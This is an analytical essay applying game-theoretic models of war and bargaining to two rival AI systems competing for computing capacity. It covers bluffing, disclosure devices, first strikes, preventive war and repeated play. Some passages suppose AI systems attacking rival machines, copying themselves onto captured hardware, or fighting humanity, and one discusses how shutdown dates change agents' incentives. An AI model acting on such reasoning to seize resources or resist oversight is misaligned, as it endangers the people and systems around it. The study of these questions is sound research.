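With software, it can also be unclear how many actors there are. In the opening example of *How to Count AIs* (2026), an agent starts seventeen instances of itself to work on a network. They could count as one agent or as seventeen. A copy may inherit only the original's trained weights, or also its instructions and the whole conversation. Two instances can also behave alike while pursuing different goals. If B consisted of seventeen instances and each independently had a 98 per cent chance of honouring a truce, there would be only about a 71 per cent chance that all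 of them did. Instances of one model would probably not be independent, so it would be more likely that all of them kept the truce, but also that many broke it at once.

A single instance may not act consistently either. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) ran leading models repeatedly on the same tasks and measured how much of their error came from random variation instead of a consistent tendency. In every task and model tested, that fraction grew as the models spent longer reasoning and acting, and larger models were not reliably more consistent. The study didn't test negotiation, but if the pattern carries over, a rival would have trouble estimating such a system's payoffs, and the system might break a truce that it would benefit from keeping.

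## When does hidden information lead to fighting?

To make a deal inside the bargaining range, A has to know where the range ends, which depends partly on what B would lose in a fight. Suppose a tough B, which keeps backups of its work, loses 10 by fighting, and a weak B, which doesn't, loses 30. Only B knows which type it is. Everything else in the running example stays the same, so fighting is worth 40 − 10 = 30 to a tough B and 40 − 30 = 10 to a weak one. A makes one final offer, and B accepts if the offer is at least as good as fighting.

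| A's offer to B | If B is tough | If B is weak |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | B accepts and A keeps 70 | B accepts and A keeps 70 |
| 10 | B fights and A expects 50 | B accepts and A keeps 90 |

A gains nothing by offering 20, because a tough B would reject it and a weak B would accept less. If A thinks B is weak with probability w, the low offer has an expected value of 90w + 50(1 − w), which is more than 70 when w is above one half. At w = 0.7 the expected value is 78, so A makes the low offer, and war follows in the 30 per cent of cases where B is tough.

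A knowingly risks war, and this is not a mistake, because the likely gain is worth more than the possible loss. Still, if war breaks out, both A and a tough B would have preferred a settlement in which A offered 35 and kept 65.

Fearon found the same trade-off in a more general model, where A can demand any share and a larger demand raises the risk of war. Unless A would lose too much by fighting, its best demand carries some risk of war. If A stood to lose 50 in the example instead of 10, it would make the low offer only if it thought B was weak with probability above 0.75. Fearon used the result to correct the historian Geoffrey Blainey, who had argued that wars usually begin when two nations disagree about their relative strength. In Fearon's model, A and B can end up fighting even though they agree about the odds.

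Hidden strength works the same way. Suppose B always loses 10 by fighting, but its chance of winning is either 0.4 or 0.2. Fighting is again worth 30 or 10 to B, and A faces the same choices as in the table. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022) gives the general rule, which comes from a model by Slantchev and Tarar. A gambles if it thinks the probability that B is strong is below g / (g + c), where g is the gap between B's two possible chances of winning and c is the two sides' combined losses as a fraction of the prize. Here the limit is 0.2 / 0.4, or one half. If each side lost 20 by fighting, the limit would fall to one third, so A takes fewer risks when war is more destructive.

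All of this assumes that A's offer is final. If A would offer 30 after B refused 10, a weak B would also refuse 10, and A would learn nothing from the refusal.

There is a little evidence that training can produce hard bargainers. DiGiovanni and Clifton cite a 2017 experiment by Lewis and colleagues, who used reinforcement learning (rewarding good results) to train an agent to negotiate without knowing what the other side valued. The agent failed to reach agreement with people more often than a model that imitated human negotiators did. It was primitive by present standards, so the experiment shows only that rewarding good deals can also lead to more failed negotiations.

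### Why B can't just say that it is tough

A tough B could try to avoid the war by telling A that it has backups. But a weak B would say the same, because it would get 30 instead of 10 if A believed it, so A has no reason to believe either of them. Fearon proved that an announcement that doesn't itself reduce B's payoff changes neither A's demand nor the risk of war, at least in equilibria where A doesn't choose its demand at random.

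His historical example is July 1914. On 21 July the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The German government had already discounted such warnings. Three days earlier its foreign secretary had written to his ambassador in London that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg."

A side may also have reason to hide its strength. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders believed they could almost certainly defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave his side a 50 percent chance of winning if it attacked immediately. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. It repeatedly offered to compromise, but the Russians refused because they thought it was too weak to fight. Fearon argues that the Japanese could not have corrected this belief by talking. The Russians would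 have had no reason to believe claims about the quality of Japan's army, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made the plan less likely to work.

A would believe a signal of toughness if sending it would leave a weak B worse off. Suppose B can cut the power to its own machines for a minute while A watches. A tough B, which has backups, loses 2 by doing this, and a weak B loses 30. If A responds with an offer of 35, a tough B ends up with 33, which is better than the 30 it expects from fighting. A weak B would end up with 5, less than the 10 it could get by doing nothing. Only a tough B would cut the power, so A can safely treat a B that does so as tough.

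But A has no reason to give B 35 afterwards. Once B has suffered the power cut, it will accept 30, which leaves it with 28 after the loss. A tough B that foresees this won't send the signal. Economists call this the hold-up problem. *Conditional Recall* (2025) describes it as one side making an investment that is useful only in its dealings with the other, which then takes advantage of the sunk cost when they bargain. Promising the 35 in advance would raise A's expected payoff from 78 to 82.5 at w = 0.7, but the promise has to be binding.

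Governments signal by building weapons, mobilising troops, signing alliances, stationing forces abroad and making public threats that would be embarrassing to abandon. Several of these signals work because they create a real danger of war, which a government willing to fight has less reason to fear. Fearon therefore warns that costly signals won't generally remove the risk of war by miscalculation and may increase it. War can also be a signal, as when a small nation fights a losing war to show that it is hard to subjugate.

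### Proof instead of talk

Software may be able to prove what it says, which governments mostly can't do. For example, B could let A inspect its backups. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that the possibility of proof alone can bring out all the hidden information. DiGiovanni and Clifton apply this result, known as unravelling, to war.

Suppose B might lose 10, 20 or 30 by fighting, so the least it would accept is 30, 20 or 10 respectively. A offers 5 more than this minimum to any B that proves its type. The toughest type proves that it would lose only 10 and gets 35. A then knows that a silent B would lose 20 or 30, so it has no reason to offer a silent B more than 20. The middle type does better by proving its type and getting 25. Only the weakest type is left to stay silent, so A offers a silent B 10. A now knows B's type in every case, and the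 two don't fight.

Without the bonus of 5, a tough B would get 30 whether it proved its type or went to war, so it would stay silent if proof reduced its payoff even slightly. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) examines a broad class of situations like this, in which the side that learns the truth uses it to push the other down to the least it will accept. In some equilibria, being able to disclose evidence can leave the informed side worse off than having none. Proof can prevent war, but it can also leave a weak B with a much worse settlement. When A thinks B is probably tough, a weak B gets 30 by keeping quiet, and unravelling would cut that to 10.

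Unravelling also stops if A isn't sure that B can prove anything. A can then no longer infer from B's silence that B is weak, because a tough B that couldn't prove its toughness would be silent too. This uncertainty seems likely to be common between AI systems from different developers, which may have no agreed way of verifying each other's claims.

### When proof exposes a weakness

A tough B may refuse to prove its toughness because the inspection would show A how to hurt it. In DiGiovanni and Clifton's main example, one country has a weak point in one of two places, and inspectors who assess its army will also learn which. Similarly, suppose B has a security flaw in one of two programs. If A attacks the flawed program, A gains 8 and B loses 15, but if A attacks the other one, A loses 12. Without further information, A has even odds of choosing the right program, so the expected value of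 attacking is 4 − 6 = −2 and A leaves both alone.

If B opens itself to inspection, A learns that B is tough and also where B's flaw is. A can then offer B 35, wait for B to accept, and attack the flaw, which leaves B with 20. A tough B would get 30 by fighting, so it refuses the inspection. A then makes its low offer and they go to war, even though B could have proved that it was tough.

DiGiovanni and Clifton cite a result by Hagenbach and colleagues that helps explain the difference. Full unravelling is guaranteed if there is no circle of types in which each would like to pass for the next. Hidden toughness creates no circle, because a weak B would like to pass for a tough one but a tough B would not like to pass for a weak one. The flaw does create a circle, because a B with a flaw in the first program wants A to think the flaw is in the second, and vice versa.

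If B could prove its toughness without revealing the flaw, unravelling would work again. That may be difficult for a neural network, because, as DiGiovanni and Clifton point out, proof might require sharing source code or all of the network's parameters, and the parts that show its strength may not be cleanly separable from the parts that can be exploited. The economist Kenneth Arrow described a similar problem in selling information, where a buyer wants to see the information before paying but has no need to pay after seeing it. *Conditional Recall* argues that the problem is especially severe among AI agents, because they can process and exploit what they learn at scale.

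### Disclosure as part of a deal

B has to reveal the flaw before it knows what A will do with the information. DiGiovanni and Clifton solve this problem by letting B disclose on condition that A has already committed to a deal. In their model, each side submits a "device", a set of instructions that reads the other side's device and then determines what its owner does and whether it discloses its secrets. B's device could disclose everything if A's device commits A to pay 35 to a tough B and 10 to a weak one, and not to exploit the flaw. Otherwise it would disclose nothing and fight.

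By their theorem, such devices can support an outcome in equilibrium if and only if it meets two conditions. First, the outcome must be feasible, meaning that some combination of actions produces it, possibly with the help of a shared lottery. Second, it must give every type of each side at least as much as that type could expect if the other side set out to punish it without revealing its own private information. The deal above meets both conditions, because a tough B gets 35 instead of 30, a weak B gets the same 10 as from fighting, and A keeps 65 or 90 instead of an expected 50.

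An earlier theorem by Françoise Forges covered players who could make conditional commitments but could not prove their types. Under their deals, no player could gain by posing as another type. The deal between A and B would not meet this condition, because a weak B would gain 25 by posing as a tough one. If B can prove its type, A can check it first.

The theorem requires that neither system can fake its disclosures, that each is sure the device it reads really controls the other, and that both trust a common source of random numbers. The published version, DiGiovanni and Clifton's *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (2023), acknowledges that neither human institutions nor AI systems of the time were transparent enough, and presents the result as an ideal standard. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) objects that revealing strategies or source code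 may be impractical, and that the two sides may implement commitments in incompatible ways.

One practical problem is that A may be able to read B's secrets from the code that contains B's device. B could keep its secrets in a separate module. Alternatively, each system could load a copy of itself into a sealed-off computer, or box. There the two copies could read all of each other's code but could not affect anything beyond the box. The copies report only what the devices allow, and if either tries to send out anything else, the box deletes its contents. Both systems then have to trust the box, though it makes none of their decisions.

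Clifton gives several reasons why advanced AI systems might still fail to disclose. A system that stops to build a more transparent successor may fall dangerously behind its rival. Systems may become able to start destructive conflicts before they can examine each other's inner workings. And for very complex systems, the only way to learn how willing one is to fight may be to run simulations of its behaviour that take a lot of computing power. He concludes that systems that don't disclose conditionally must be unable to, since those that can always have an efficient equilibrium available. This goes too far, because the two sides can still miscoordinate, for example if A's device is set to accept only a payment of 31 and B's only a payment of 35.

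### Could the systems simulate the war?

If A and B can't agree on who would win, they could simulate the war and treat the result as binding. Clifton suggests a similar scheme. One side must first commit not to use what it learns from the other's disclosure. The other then discloses its secret technology and its chance of winning, and the two hold a lottery with those odds. A simulation could replace the lottery when the odds are too hard to calculate.

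Like the lottery over an indivisible prize, a simulated war would be worth 60 to A and 40 to B, more than either expects from a real one. A also doesn't have to find out whether B is tough, because the simulation settles who gets the capacity without the losses of a real war. But the simulator needs accurate information about both systems' weapons and defences, so the problem of disclosure returns. Even the result alone can reveal secrets. If A expected to win easily and the simulation gives B an even chance, A will suspect a hidden weapon and start looking for it. Both sides would have to commit to accepting the result before running the simulation.

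A may also have good reason to refuse a simulated war. At w = 0.7, making the low offer is worth 78 to A, while a simulated war is worth only 60. If B could demand a simulation whenever it disliked an offer, even a weak B would refuse an offer of 10, because it could expect 40 from the simulation. A would then lose the advantage it gets from B's incentive to avoid a real fight. Simulated war is therefore most attractive when neither side can impose a final offer, or when both already expect to fight.

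A simpler option is a real contest over something small, such as one machine out of a hundred. In Anthropic's experiment on a shared server, agents running Claude Mythos 5 arranged a contest of their own. A small contest doesn't require an accurate simulator, but each side has reason to hold back its best weapon for the larger fight.

### Do AI systems know enough about each other?

Goldstein argues that hidden information makes war between AI and humanity unusually likely. Nobody knows how to turn a score on a benchmark, a standard test of AI ability that may be multiple-choice, into a chance of winning a war. AI systems find their own strategies during training, so even their developers have little insight into how the systems will pursue a goal, and the systems can behave unpredictably in new surroundings. The two sides might fight over information or control of the internet, and there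 are few earlier conflicts of this kind to learn from. Biological and chemical weapons may do nothing to a machine, and an AI may make decisions far faster than people can.

These factors would make the outcome hard to predict, but Goldstein accepts that this isn't enough to make the two sides disagree, since both could be equally unsure and still give the same odds. He adds that people and AI systems may analyse evidence differently, and that people may be overconfident because they can't imagine an AI as anything but a docile tool. Both sides also have reason to bluff, which may work better when there is already so much uncertainty.

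Some of these obstacles should be smaller between two AI systems. They run on similar hardware at roughly similar speeds, and neither is likely to assume that software can't fight. They could also build a track record quickly by running thousands of trial contests. But neural networks are still hard to interpret, and an AI system may understand another network no better than its developers do. DiGiovanni and Clifton doubt that independently trained systems will be able to understand each other's commitments unless their developers coordinate.

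Copies of one model should be the most likely to agree on the odds of winning once they share their information. Fearon relies on the economist John Harsanyi's argument that rational agents with the same information should reach the same conclusions, so only private information can make them disagree about the odds. Human analysts with the same information often still disagree because they handle complicated problems differently. Two copies of a model are more likely to reason alike, although even a single model can give different answers to the same question on different runs.

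Two copies of the same system can still lack information about each other, because their instructions, hardware, allies and stored data may differ. In the example, A needs to know whether B has backups, and it can't learn that from B's weights, even if they are identical to its own. A also can't trust B's word, because it can work out that it would bluff in B's place.

Copies do have an advantage in knowing each other's flaws. An input that can disable one will probably disable the other, so neither reveals much by letting the other inspect its weights. But this also means that each already knows how to attack the other, and whichever attacks first may leave its rival unable to respond.

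## When does fear of being attacked or overtaken lead to fighting?

Even if A and B know everything about each other, a deal can fail because one of them would later gain by breaking it. Fearon illustrates this commitment problem with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both would rather live in peace than fight a duel. Without a sheriff, neither can rely on the other's promise to leave him alone. The threat of revenge doesn't help, because a gunslinger killed in an ambush can't retaliate.

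### What a first strike is worth

A first-strike advantage is how much attacking first raises a side's chance of winning. Suppose it is d for both systems. A then wins with probability 0.6 + d if it attacks first, 0.6 − d if B attacks first, and 0.6 if they attack at the same time. Attacking first is worth 100(0.6 + d) − 10 = 50 + 100d to A, and 30 + 100d to B.

Each side keeps the peace only if its share is at least what it could expect to get from a surprise attack. Together they need 80 + 200d, and only 100 units are available, so a peaceful division exists only if d is at most 0.10. At d = 0.05, A's share can be anywhere from 55 to 65, which is half the original range. At d = 0.10, the only peaceful split is 60 for A and 40 for B. At d = 0.15, A would need 65 and B would need 45, which together is 10 more than the 100 units available.

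At d = 0.15, both systems would still prefer a 60–40 split to open war. If both attack, neither gets the advantage of striking first, so A expects 50 and B 30. But each could gain 5 by attacking if the other didn't, so they are in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Baliga and Sjöström note that a binding treaty would solve the problem only if the two sides could sign it before either had a chance to attack.

Reducing the attacker's losses does not by itself have this effect. If the attacker lost 4 instead of 10, A would need 56 and B 36, which leaves 8 units to bargain over. Even if the attacker lost nothing, they would need only 60 and 40. Fearon shows that the commitment problem arises only when striking first improves the odds of winning. For software, then, whether surprise decides who wins matters more than how little the attacker loses in an intrusion.

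Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages often cause wars on their own. European leaders in July 1914 held extreme views about the value of striking first, yet they had been living at peace with the same weapons. He thinks it more plausible that first-strike advantages make other causes of war worse by narrowing the bargaining range. At d = 0.05, the largest misjudgement A and B can make and still settle is half what it was before.

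### How likely must an attack seem?

When d is below 0.10, a system that trusts its rival has no reason to attack, but one that expects an attack does. With a 60–40 split and d = 0.05, the payoffs form a Stag Hunt:

| d = 0.05 | B: restraint | B: attack |
|---|---|---|
| A: restraint | 60, 40 | 45, 35 |
| A: attack | 55, 25 | 50, 30 |

If A thinks B will attack with probability q, restraint is worth 60 − 15q to A and attacking is worth 55 − 5q. Attacking is the better choice once q exceeds one half. The same limit applies to B. For other values of d up to 0.10, the limit is 1 − 10d, so it falls quickly as surprise becomes more valuable:

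| First-strike advantage | Peaceful shares for A | Chance of attack above which attacking is better |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 52 to 68 | 80% |
| 0.05 | 55 to 65 | 50% |
| 0.08 | 58 to 62 | 20% |
| 0.09 | 59 to 61 | 10% |

Defensive preparations can push a rival over this limit. If B installs a tool that can lock A's accounts, intending to use it only if A attacks, A may reasonably think B has become more likely to attack. Political scientists call this the security dilemma, in which one side's efforts to make itself safer make the other less safe. Researchers have put language models into simulations of it.

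### How small doubts grow

A and B may each attack out of fear that the other will. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether such fears could reinforce each other until two rational players fought over very little. One of his examples was a householder who meets a burglar downstairs. Either may shoot first because he thinks the other is about to shoot, or because he thinks the other expects him to.

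In Schelling's model, each player has a known chance of attacking when it shouldn't, through irrationality or by mistake. His payoffs match those of A and B at d = 0.05 if payoffs are measured relative to the result of mutual attack, in units of 10. If each side has a 20 per cent chance of such an attack, both still do best to hold back, so each side's chance of attacking stays at 20 per cent. If B's chance is 80 per cent, A attacks in self-defence, and B foresees this and attacks too.

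Schelling therefore found no gradual build-up between calculating players. Either the known chance of a mistake is enough to make one side attack, or neither side has further reason to worry. He did find a spiral between nervous players, where each side's chance of attacking rises with the other's. If each side's chance is 5 per cent plus half of the other's, both settle at 10 per cent. Raising the half to nine-tenths brings both to 50 per cent. An AI system that picks its actions partly at random, and picks hostile ones more often when its surroundings look threatening, may be closer to the nervous player than to the calculating one.

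Small doubts can also grow between calculating players if neither knows how reluctant the other is to attack. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, attacking brings an extra loss that differs from player to player, and each player knows only its own. Suppose d is 0.2 and each system's extra loss is equally likely to be anywhere from 9 to 19.5. If A's extra loss is k, restraint is worth 60 − 30q to A and attacking is worth 70 − 20q − k, so A attacks if k is below 10 + 10q.

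A system whose cost is below 10 will attack whatever it expects its rival to do, and there is about a 10 per cent chance that a given rival is such a system. Any other system would hold back if it were sure its rival would too, but a 10 per cent risk of being attacked is enough to make those with costs just above 10 attack as well. That raises the chance of an attack to 19 per cent, which leads systems with slightly higher costs to attack and raises the chance to 27 per cent, then 35, and eventually 100. War is then certain, although every system would have preferred mutual restraint to mutual attack.

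Baliga and Sjöström call this the Hobbesian trap. Thomas Hobbes wrote that because people can't tell the wicked from the righteous, even the most honest must suspect others and defend themselves. The trap arises only if no rival would hold back when it expected an attack. If costs ran from 9 to 25 in the example, systems with costs above 20 would always hold back, and the chance of an attack would settle at about 17 per cent.

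### Can the two sides calm each other?

Fearon thought it far-fetched that two states would fight in a pure Stag Hunt, since both want peace and could talk to each other. It is harder for talk to prevent fighting in a Hobbesian trap, because a system that would attack no matter what would also claim to be peaceful. Baliga and Sjöström find that talk can still work if such systems are rare enough, but only between the systems most reluctant to fight, which exchange friendly messages and then take the risk of not attacking.

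A side can also visibly give up the means to attack. In a version of the model based on work by Andrew Kydd, each player first decides whether to mobilise, and one that hasn't mobilised cannot attack. Not mobilising reassures a frightened rival but leaves the player exposed to one that is sure to attack, so again only the players most reluctant to fight take the risk. The software equivalent might be for A to surrender its login credentials for B's machines.

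Schelling also argued that a side may gain by helping its rival guard against surprise attack. Suppose d is 0.08 and both systems know that B has a 30 per cent chance of attacking by mistake. That is above the 20 per cent limit, so both attack, with expected payoffs of 50 for A and 30 for B. If A pays for better alarms on B's machines and this cuts A's first-strike advantage to 0.05, A does better to hold back. Its expected payoff rises to about 55, before the cost of the alarms, and B's rises to about 39. Schelling compared this to two distrustful partners who each keep a padlock on their shared vault, where if one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him.

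### Fighting before the odds get worse

A system may attack because it expects to become weaker, even if its rival has no plans to attack. This is a preventive war. In a pre-emptive war, a system attacks to forestall an attack that seems imminent. Suppose the disputed capacity yields 100 in each of two periods, and the winner of a war keeps the yield of both. If A has a 60% chance of winning and each side loses 10 by fighting, war now is worth 0.6 × 200 − 10 = 110 to A and 0.4 × 200 − 10 = 70 to B. Both would do better by sharing each period's yield 60 to 40, which would give them 120 and 80.

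Now suppose that A's chance of winning will fall to p in the second period. A war at that point would be worth 100p − 10 to A. If B can make the final offer by then, it will concede no more than this, so it has to make up the difference today:

| A's later chance of winning | What B concedes later | What A needs today |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 50 | 60 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 70 |
| 0.3 | 20 | 90 |
| 0.2 | 10 | 100 |
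| 0.1 | 0 | 110 |

Even if B hands over everything today, A ends up with 100 + 100p − 10 = 90 + 100p. That is less than 110 when p is below 0.2, so nothing B can offer today will stop A from attacking. B would gladly promise A 60 in each period if A believed it, but A knows that B will gain by breaking the promise once B is stronger.

Fearon stresses that the declining side in such a war fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger. It doesn't have to fear a later attack as well, and neither side has misjudged the other.

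The limit of 0.2 depends on B making the final offer in the second period. If A made that offer instead, A would get 10 + 100p later, and B could always prevent war by handing over today's 100. That may not be enough when more of the prize lies in the future. With ten periods instead of two, war now is worth 590 to A. If A's chance of winning will drop below about 0.53 after the first period, A attacks even if it can make every later offer. Patience makes this kind of war more likely because a lasting prize outweighs the one-time cost of fighting for it.

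Powell proved a general version of this result. A rising side can credibly promise only what it couldn't later take by force. War follows when the amount it could take grows by more than the two sides would save by not fighting. For example, if fighting permanently destroyed a fifth of the capacity, a patient A would attack only if its chance of winning was about to fall by more than 0.25.

Powell also showed that first strikes work in the same way. At d = 0.15, A wins with probability 0.75 if it attacks now and 0.45 if it waits and B attacks. Continuing to negotiate therefore risks a large loss of power.

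Historical evidence is stronger for preventive war than for pre-emptive war, though historians can rarely isolate one cause. Fearon quotes A. J. P. Taylor's judgement that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 started as a preventive war. In 1914 German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power. But they also seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down, so Fearon concludes that the fear made them more willing to risk war but was not its only cause.

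A rising side that foresees the danger has reason to limit its own growth. If B could keep A's later chance of winning at 0.3, B would have to give A 90 today but would still end up with 10 + 80 = 90, more than the 70 it expects from war. Fearon sees a similar logic in the old European practice of compensation, in which states that gained territory were expected to let their rivals make matching gains.

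### Concessions that strengthen the rival

A and B would fight with computing capacity as well as over it, so any capacity that A gives B makes B more dangerous. Baliga and Sjöström call this Ethelred's trap, after the English king who tried to buy off Danish invaders. Suppose there is a single period in which A holds 90 units and B holds 10. B's chance of winning is 50 per cent plus 0.4 percentage points for each unit it holds, and each side again loses 10 by fighting.

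War is worth 54 − 10 = 44 to B at first, so A might try to keep the peace by raising B's holding to 44. But that would raise B's chance of winning to about 68 per cent and make war worth 58 to B, so B would want more. B would be satisfied only when it held about 67. That would leave A with 33, less than the 36 that fighting at the start is worth to it, so A fights.

Making concessions in smaller steps can prevent war. Powell describes a later model of Fearon's in which one side keeps making small demands and the other always does at least as well by conceding as by fighting. War never breaks out as long as each side's probability of winning changes smoothly with each concession. Conceding a mountain pass or a river crossing may change that probability suddenly, but if fighting destroys a fifth of the prize, the jump must be at least 0.25 to guarantee war. Computing capacity comes in small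 units, which should make gradual transfers easier. The danger would return if reaching some total amount let a system do something new, such as train a much stronger successor.

### Which features of AI systems matter?

Goldstein makes the main published argument that AI will enlarge these effects. He expects power to shift quickly because AI capabilities grow with data and computing power, sometimes in jumps, and because AI systems may improve themselves. A bargain that suits both sides today may therefore not suit them for long. He proposes capping increases in AI capabilities, much as B might limit its own growth. His argument is about AI and humanity, and it isn't evidence of how two AI systems would behave. The danger between A and B comes from one of them pulling ahead or being about to. If they improve at the same rate, the odds between them needn't change.

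*Freeing Thucydides*, a self-described speculative essay, argues that AI could also remove the commitment problem. It suggests that rival systems could inspect each other's weights or jointly train a successor to enforce their deal. It concedes that someone might sabotage the successor, that inspecting weights doesn't reveal how a model will behave, and that faster change makes commitments harder to keep. A reader objected that the essay needed to explain why AI would improve coordination faster than it raised the risk of one side taking everything. The argument depends on which happens first, because an enforcer that arrives after A has reason to attack comes too late.

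Cyberattacks would increase the advantage of striking first if the first intruder could lock out its rival before the rival could respond. Baliga and Sjöström note that when a quick response is crucial, a faulty warning system can start a war because nobody has time to correct the mistake. Two programs that react within seconds would leave even less time, unless they could safely wait.

An AI system's ability to copy itself can make peace harder or easier. A system that can fill captured machines with copies of itself gains strength quickly from each concession, which worsens Ethelred's trap. But copies in many places make a surprise attack less likely to succeed. Suppose a successful surprise is worth 0.15 to the attacker, but half of all attacks gain nothing from surprise because they miss the rival's backups. The average advantage is then 0.075, so peace is possible again, and each side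 can tolerate up to a 25 per cent chance of attack.

American strategists reasoned the same way about bombers and missiles. A RAND memorandum, *Objectives of the United States Military Posture*, recommended spreading B-47 bombers over more airfields in an emergency, and hardening and dispersing the data processing and communications used for defence. In *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, Schelling argued that forces able to survive an attack reduce the danger of pre-emptive and false-alarm wars. He also warned that concern about surprise attack can reverse the usual case for limiting missile numbers. If a side needs ten missiles to survive a strike that would destroy nine in ten, it can accept a limit of 100 but not one of 50. By the same reasoning, limiting the number of copies an AI system may keep could give its rival more reason to attack. These arguments show how protection can change the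 incentives, but not how large a first-strike advantage real AI systems would have.

Backups can also weaken the case for preventive war, which depends on the winner keeping what it wins. If a beaten system could restore itself by the second period and bargain as though it had never lost, a war now would decide only who gets the first period's 100 units. Any deal in the original bargaining range could then prevent the war.

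## Does expecting to meet again keep the peace?

If A and B expect to meet many times, each can threaten to punish an attack later. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, where both sides attack if they play only once, this threat can make mutual restraint an equilibrium, but only if the victim of an attack would survive to retaliate.

### How retaliation sustains restraint

Suppose A and B play the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly, with a chance r of another round after each one. Both follow the grim trigger strategy, holding back until someone attacks and then attacking in every later round. While both hold back, each gets −1 per round. A system that attacks first gets 0 instead of −1 in that round, but −2 instead of −1 in every later round. It therefore gains 1 once and loses 1 in each later round. The expected number of later rounds is r / (1 − r), so attacking first brings no net gain in expectation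 if this number is at least 1, which means that r is at least one half.

More generally, if an attacker gains g once and loses l in each later round, r must be at least g / (g + l) to deter the attack. If the attacker gained 3 instead of 1, with l still at 1, the threshold would rise to 0.75.

Two rounds of retaliation are enough to deter an attack in this game if r is at least about 0.62. One round is never enough, because a loss of 1 in a round that may not happen can't outweigh a certain gain of 1 now. With a shorter punishment, one accidental attack doesn't end cooperation for good, as it would if retaliation were permanent.

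r can also reflect how much a system values later rounds. If A has a 0.8 chance of reaching the next round and values payoffs there at 0.9 of what they are worth today, its r is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. An agent whose goal covers only its current task has an r of zero when the next round comes after that task ends, even if the software keeps running.

The peace that the grim trigger sustains is one case of a broader result, the folk theorem. If players are patient enough, they can sustain in equilibrium any pattern of play that gives each of them a higher average payoff per round than it could guarantee itself. In this game, each side can guarantee itself −2 by always attacking. Mutual restraint gives both sides more than that, but so do some patterns that favor one side. If A attacks in every third round and B always holds back, A averages −0.67 and B −1.67. A patient B will accept this if the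 alternative is a permanent fight.

So the theorem shows only that peace is possible. Caro-Burnett, Galiani and Torrens (2023), in *The Elusive Quest for Disarmed Peace*, note that two states could even be in equilibrium with peace in odd-numbered periods and war in even-numbered ones. Explaining that pattern would require saying that diplomacy fails every second period.

### When both sides know the last round

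Suppose A and B know that their server will shut down after round ten. Neither can be punished later for what it does in round ten, so both attack. In round nine, each knows that the other will attack in round ten whatever happens now, so holding back gains nothing and both attack again. The same logic applies to every earlier round, so they fight from the start. Game theorists call this reasoning backward induction.

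If both agents know how many rounds they will play, cooperation would unravel over a hundred rounds just as it would over ten. The grim trigger sustains restraint because another round may always follow. Announcing the date on which two rival agents will be retired could therefore remove their reason to cooperate today, and leaving the date open might preserve it.

The argument that a known last round undermines restraint requires each side to reason backward from that round to the first and to expect its rival to do the same, which people and language models may not do. It also doesn't apply to every game. In the Stag Hunt, mutual restraint is an equilibrium even in the last round, so it can last even when both sides know when the game will end.

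### A destroyed rival can't retaliate

Caro-Burnett and colleagues point out that governments should be well placed to sustain the cooperation possible under the folk theorem. Most disputes involve only a few governments, which last a long time and employ diplomats and military experts to plan for every contingency. Yet history is full of arms races and wars. Caro-Burnett and colleagues propose that this is because a state sometimes gets the chance to eliminate its rival.

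Suppose A and B are evenly matched, peace gives each of them 50 in every round, and each round counts r times as much as the one before. A surprise strike decides the contest for good. The attacker has a 0.6 probability of getting all 100 in this and every later round, and otherwise gets nothing. Either way, it loses k once by striking. Peace is worth 50 / (1 − r) and a strike is worth 60 / (1 − r) − k, so each side holds back only if k is at least 10 / (1 − r).

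| Chance of another round | Expected number of rounds | Cost needed to deter a strike |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 20 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 50 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 1,000 |

A longer future now makes attack more tempting, because the attacker suffers the losses of fighting only once but expects to gain 10 in every round. The threat of later punishment doesn't deter it, since a successful strike leaves nobody to retaliate and a failed one leaves the attacker with nothing more to lose. Changing the division wouldn't help either, because whichever side got less than 50 would have more reason to strike.

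A long future doesn't favour attack in every contest, though. In the running example, A wins with probability 0.6 whoever attacks first. A 60–40 split therefore gives each side as much per round as it could expect from war, and neither gains by fighting, however long the future is. But a longer future multiplies whatever a strike gains or loses per round, while the cost of the strike stays the same, so a smaller first-strike advantage is enough to make attacking worthwhile. If fighting costs each side 10, A and B can still settle in a single contest with a first-strike advantage of up to 0.10. If there is a 0.9 chance of another round after each one, that limit falls to 0.01.

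Software rivals might meet thousands of times a day. This would discourage small betrayals, because each one gains little compared with all the encounters that follow, but it wouldn't help prevent elimination. If A and B divided the capacity daily instead of monthly, the daily prize would be a thirtieth as large and the chance of another round would be much closer to 1. With a monthly r of 0.9, an attacker must lose at least 100 by striking for peace to hold. With daily rounds and the same expected future, it must lose at least about 95.

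Patience can therefore keep the peace up to a point and undermine it beyond that. Suppose A could also raid B without destroying it. A would get 60 in that round, but if the two sides then raided each other in every later round, each would get 40 per round. The threat of endless raiding prevents the first raid if r is at least 0.5. But if a strike reduces the attacker's payoff by 100, a system facing endless raids would rather try to eliminate its rival once r exceeds 0.8, and above 0.9 it would strike even a peaceful rival.

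### When the odds keep changing

Dividing the capacity in proportion to strength keeps the peace only while strength doesn't change. *When Does Predation Dominate Collusion?* (Wiseman, 2016) models firms that can either keep prices high together or start a price war to drive rivals permanently out of business. Each firm's financial strength changes randomly over time, and stronger firms are more likely to survive a price war.

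The argument works for A and B too. Suppose A's chance of winning a war drifts slowly between 0.2 and 0.8, while B's moves the opposite way. If the peace lasted, either side could wait until its own chance reached 0.8 and then attack, which would be worth about 80 per round to a very patient system. Peace would have to give each side at least that much, but they have only 100 per round to share. So the peace can't last, and a side at its strongest has reason to attack before its position gets worse. As in a preventive war, B can't credibly promise a strong A 80 per round forever.

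Wiseman proved that if firms are patient enough and no new ones can enter, every equilibrium involves a price war that starts quickly and continues until at most one firm is left. He called this an anti-folk theorem. It extends the preventive-war argument, because in his model the prospect of large but gradual shifts in power is enough to start a war. Powell had thought that shifts caused by different rates of economic growth were too small to do so.

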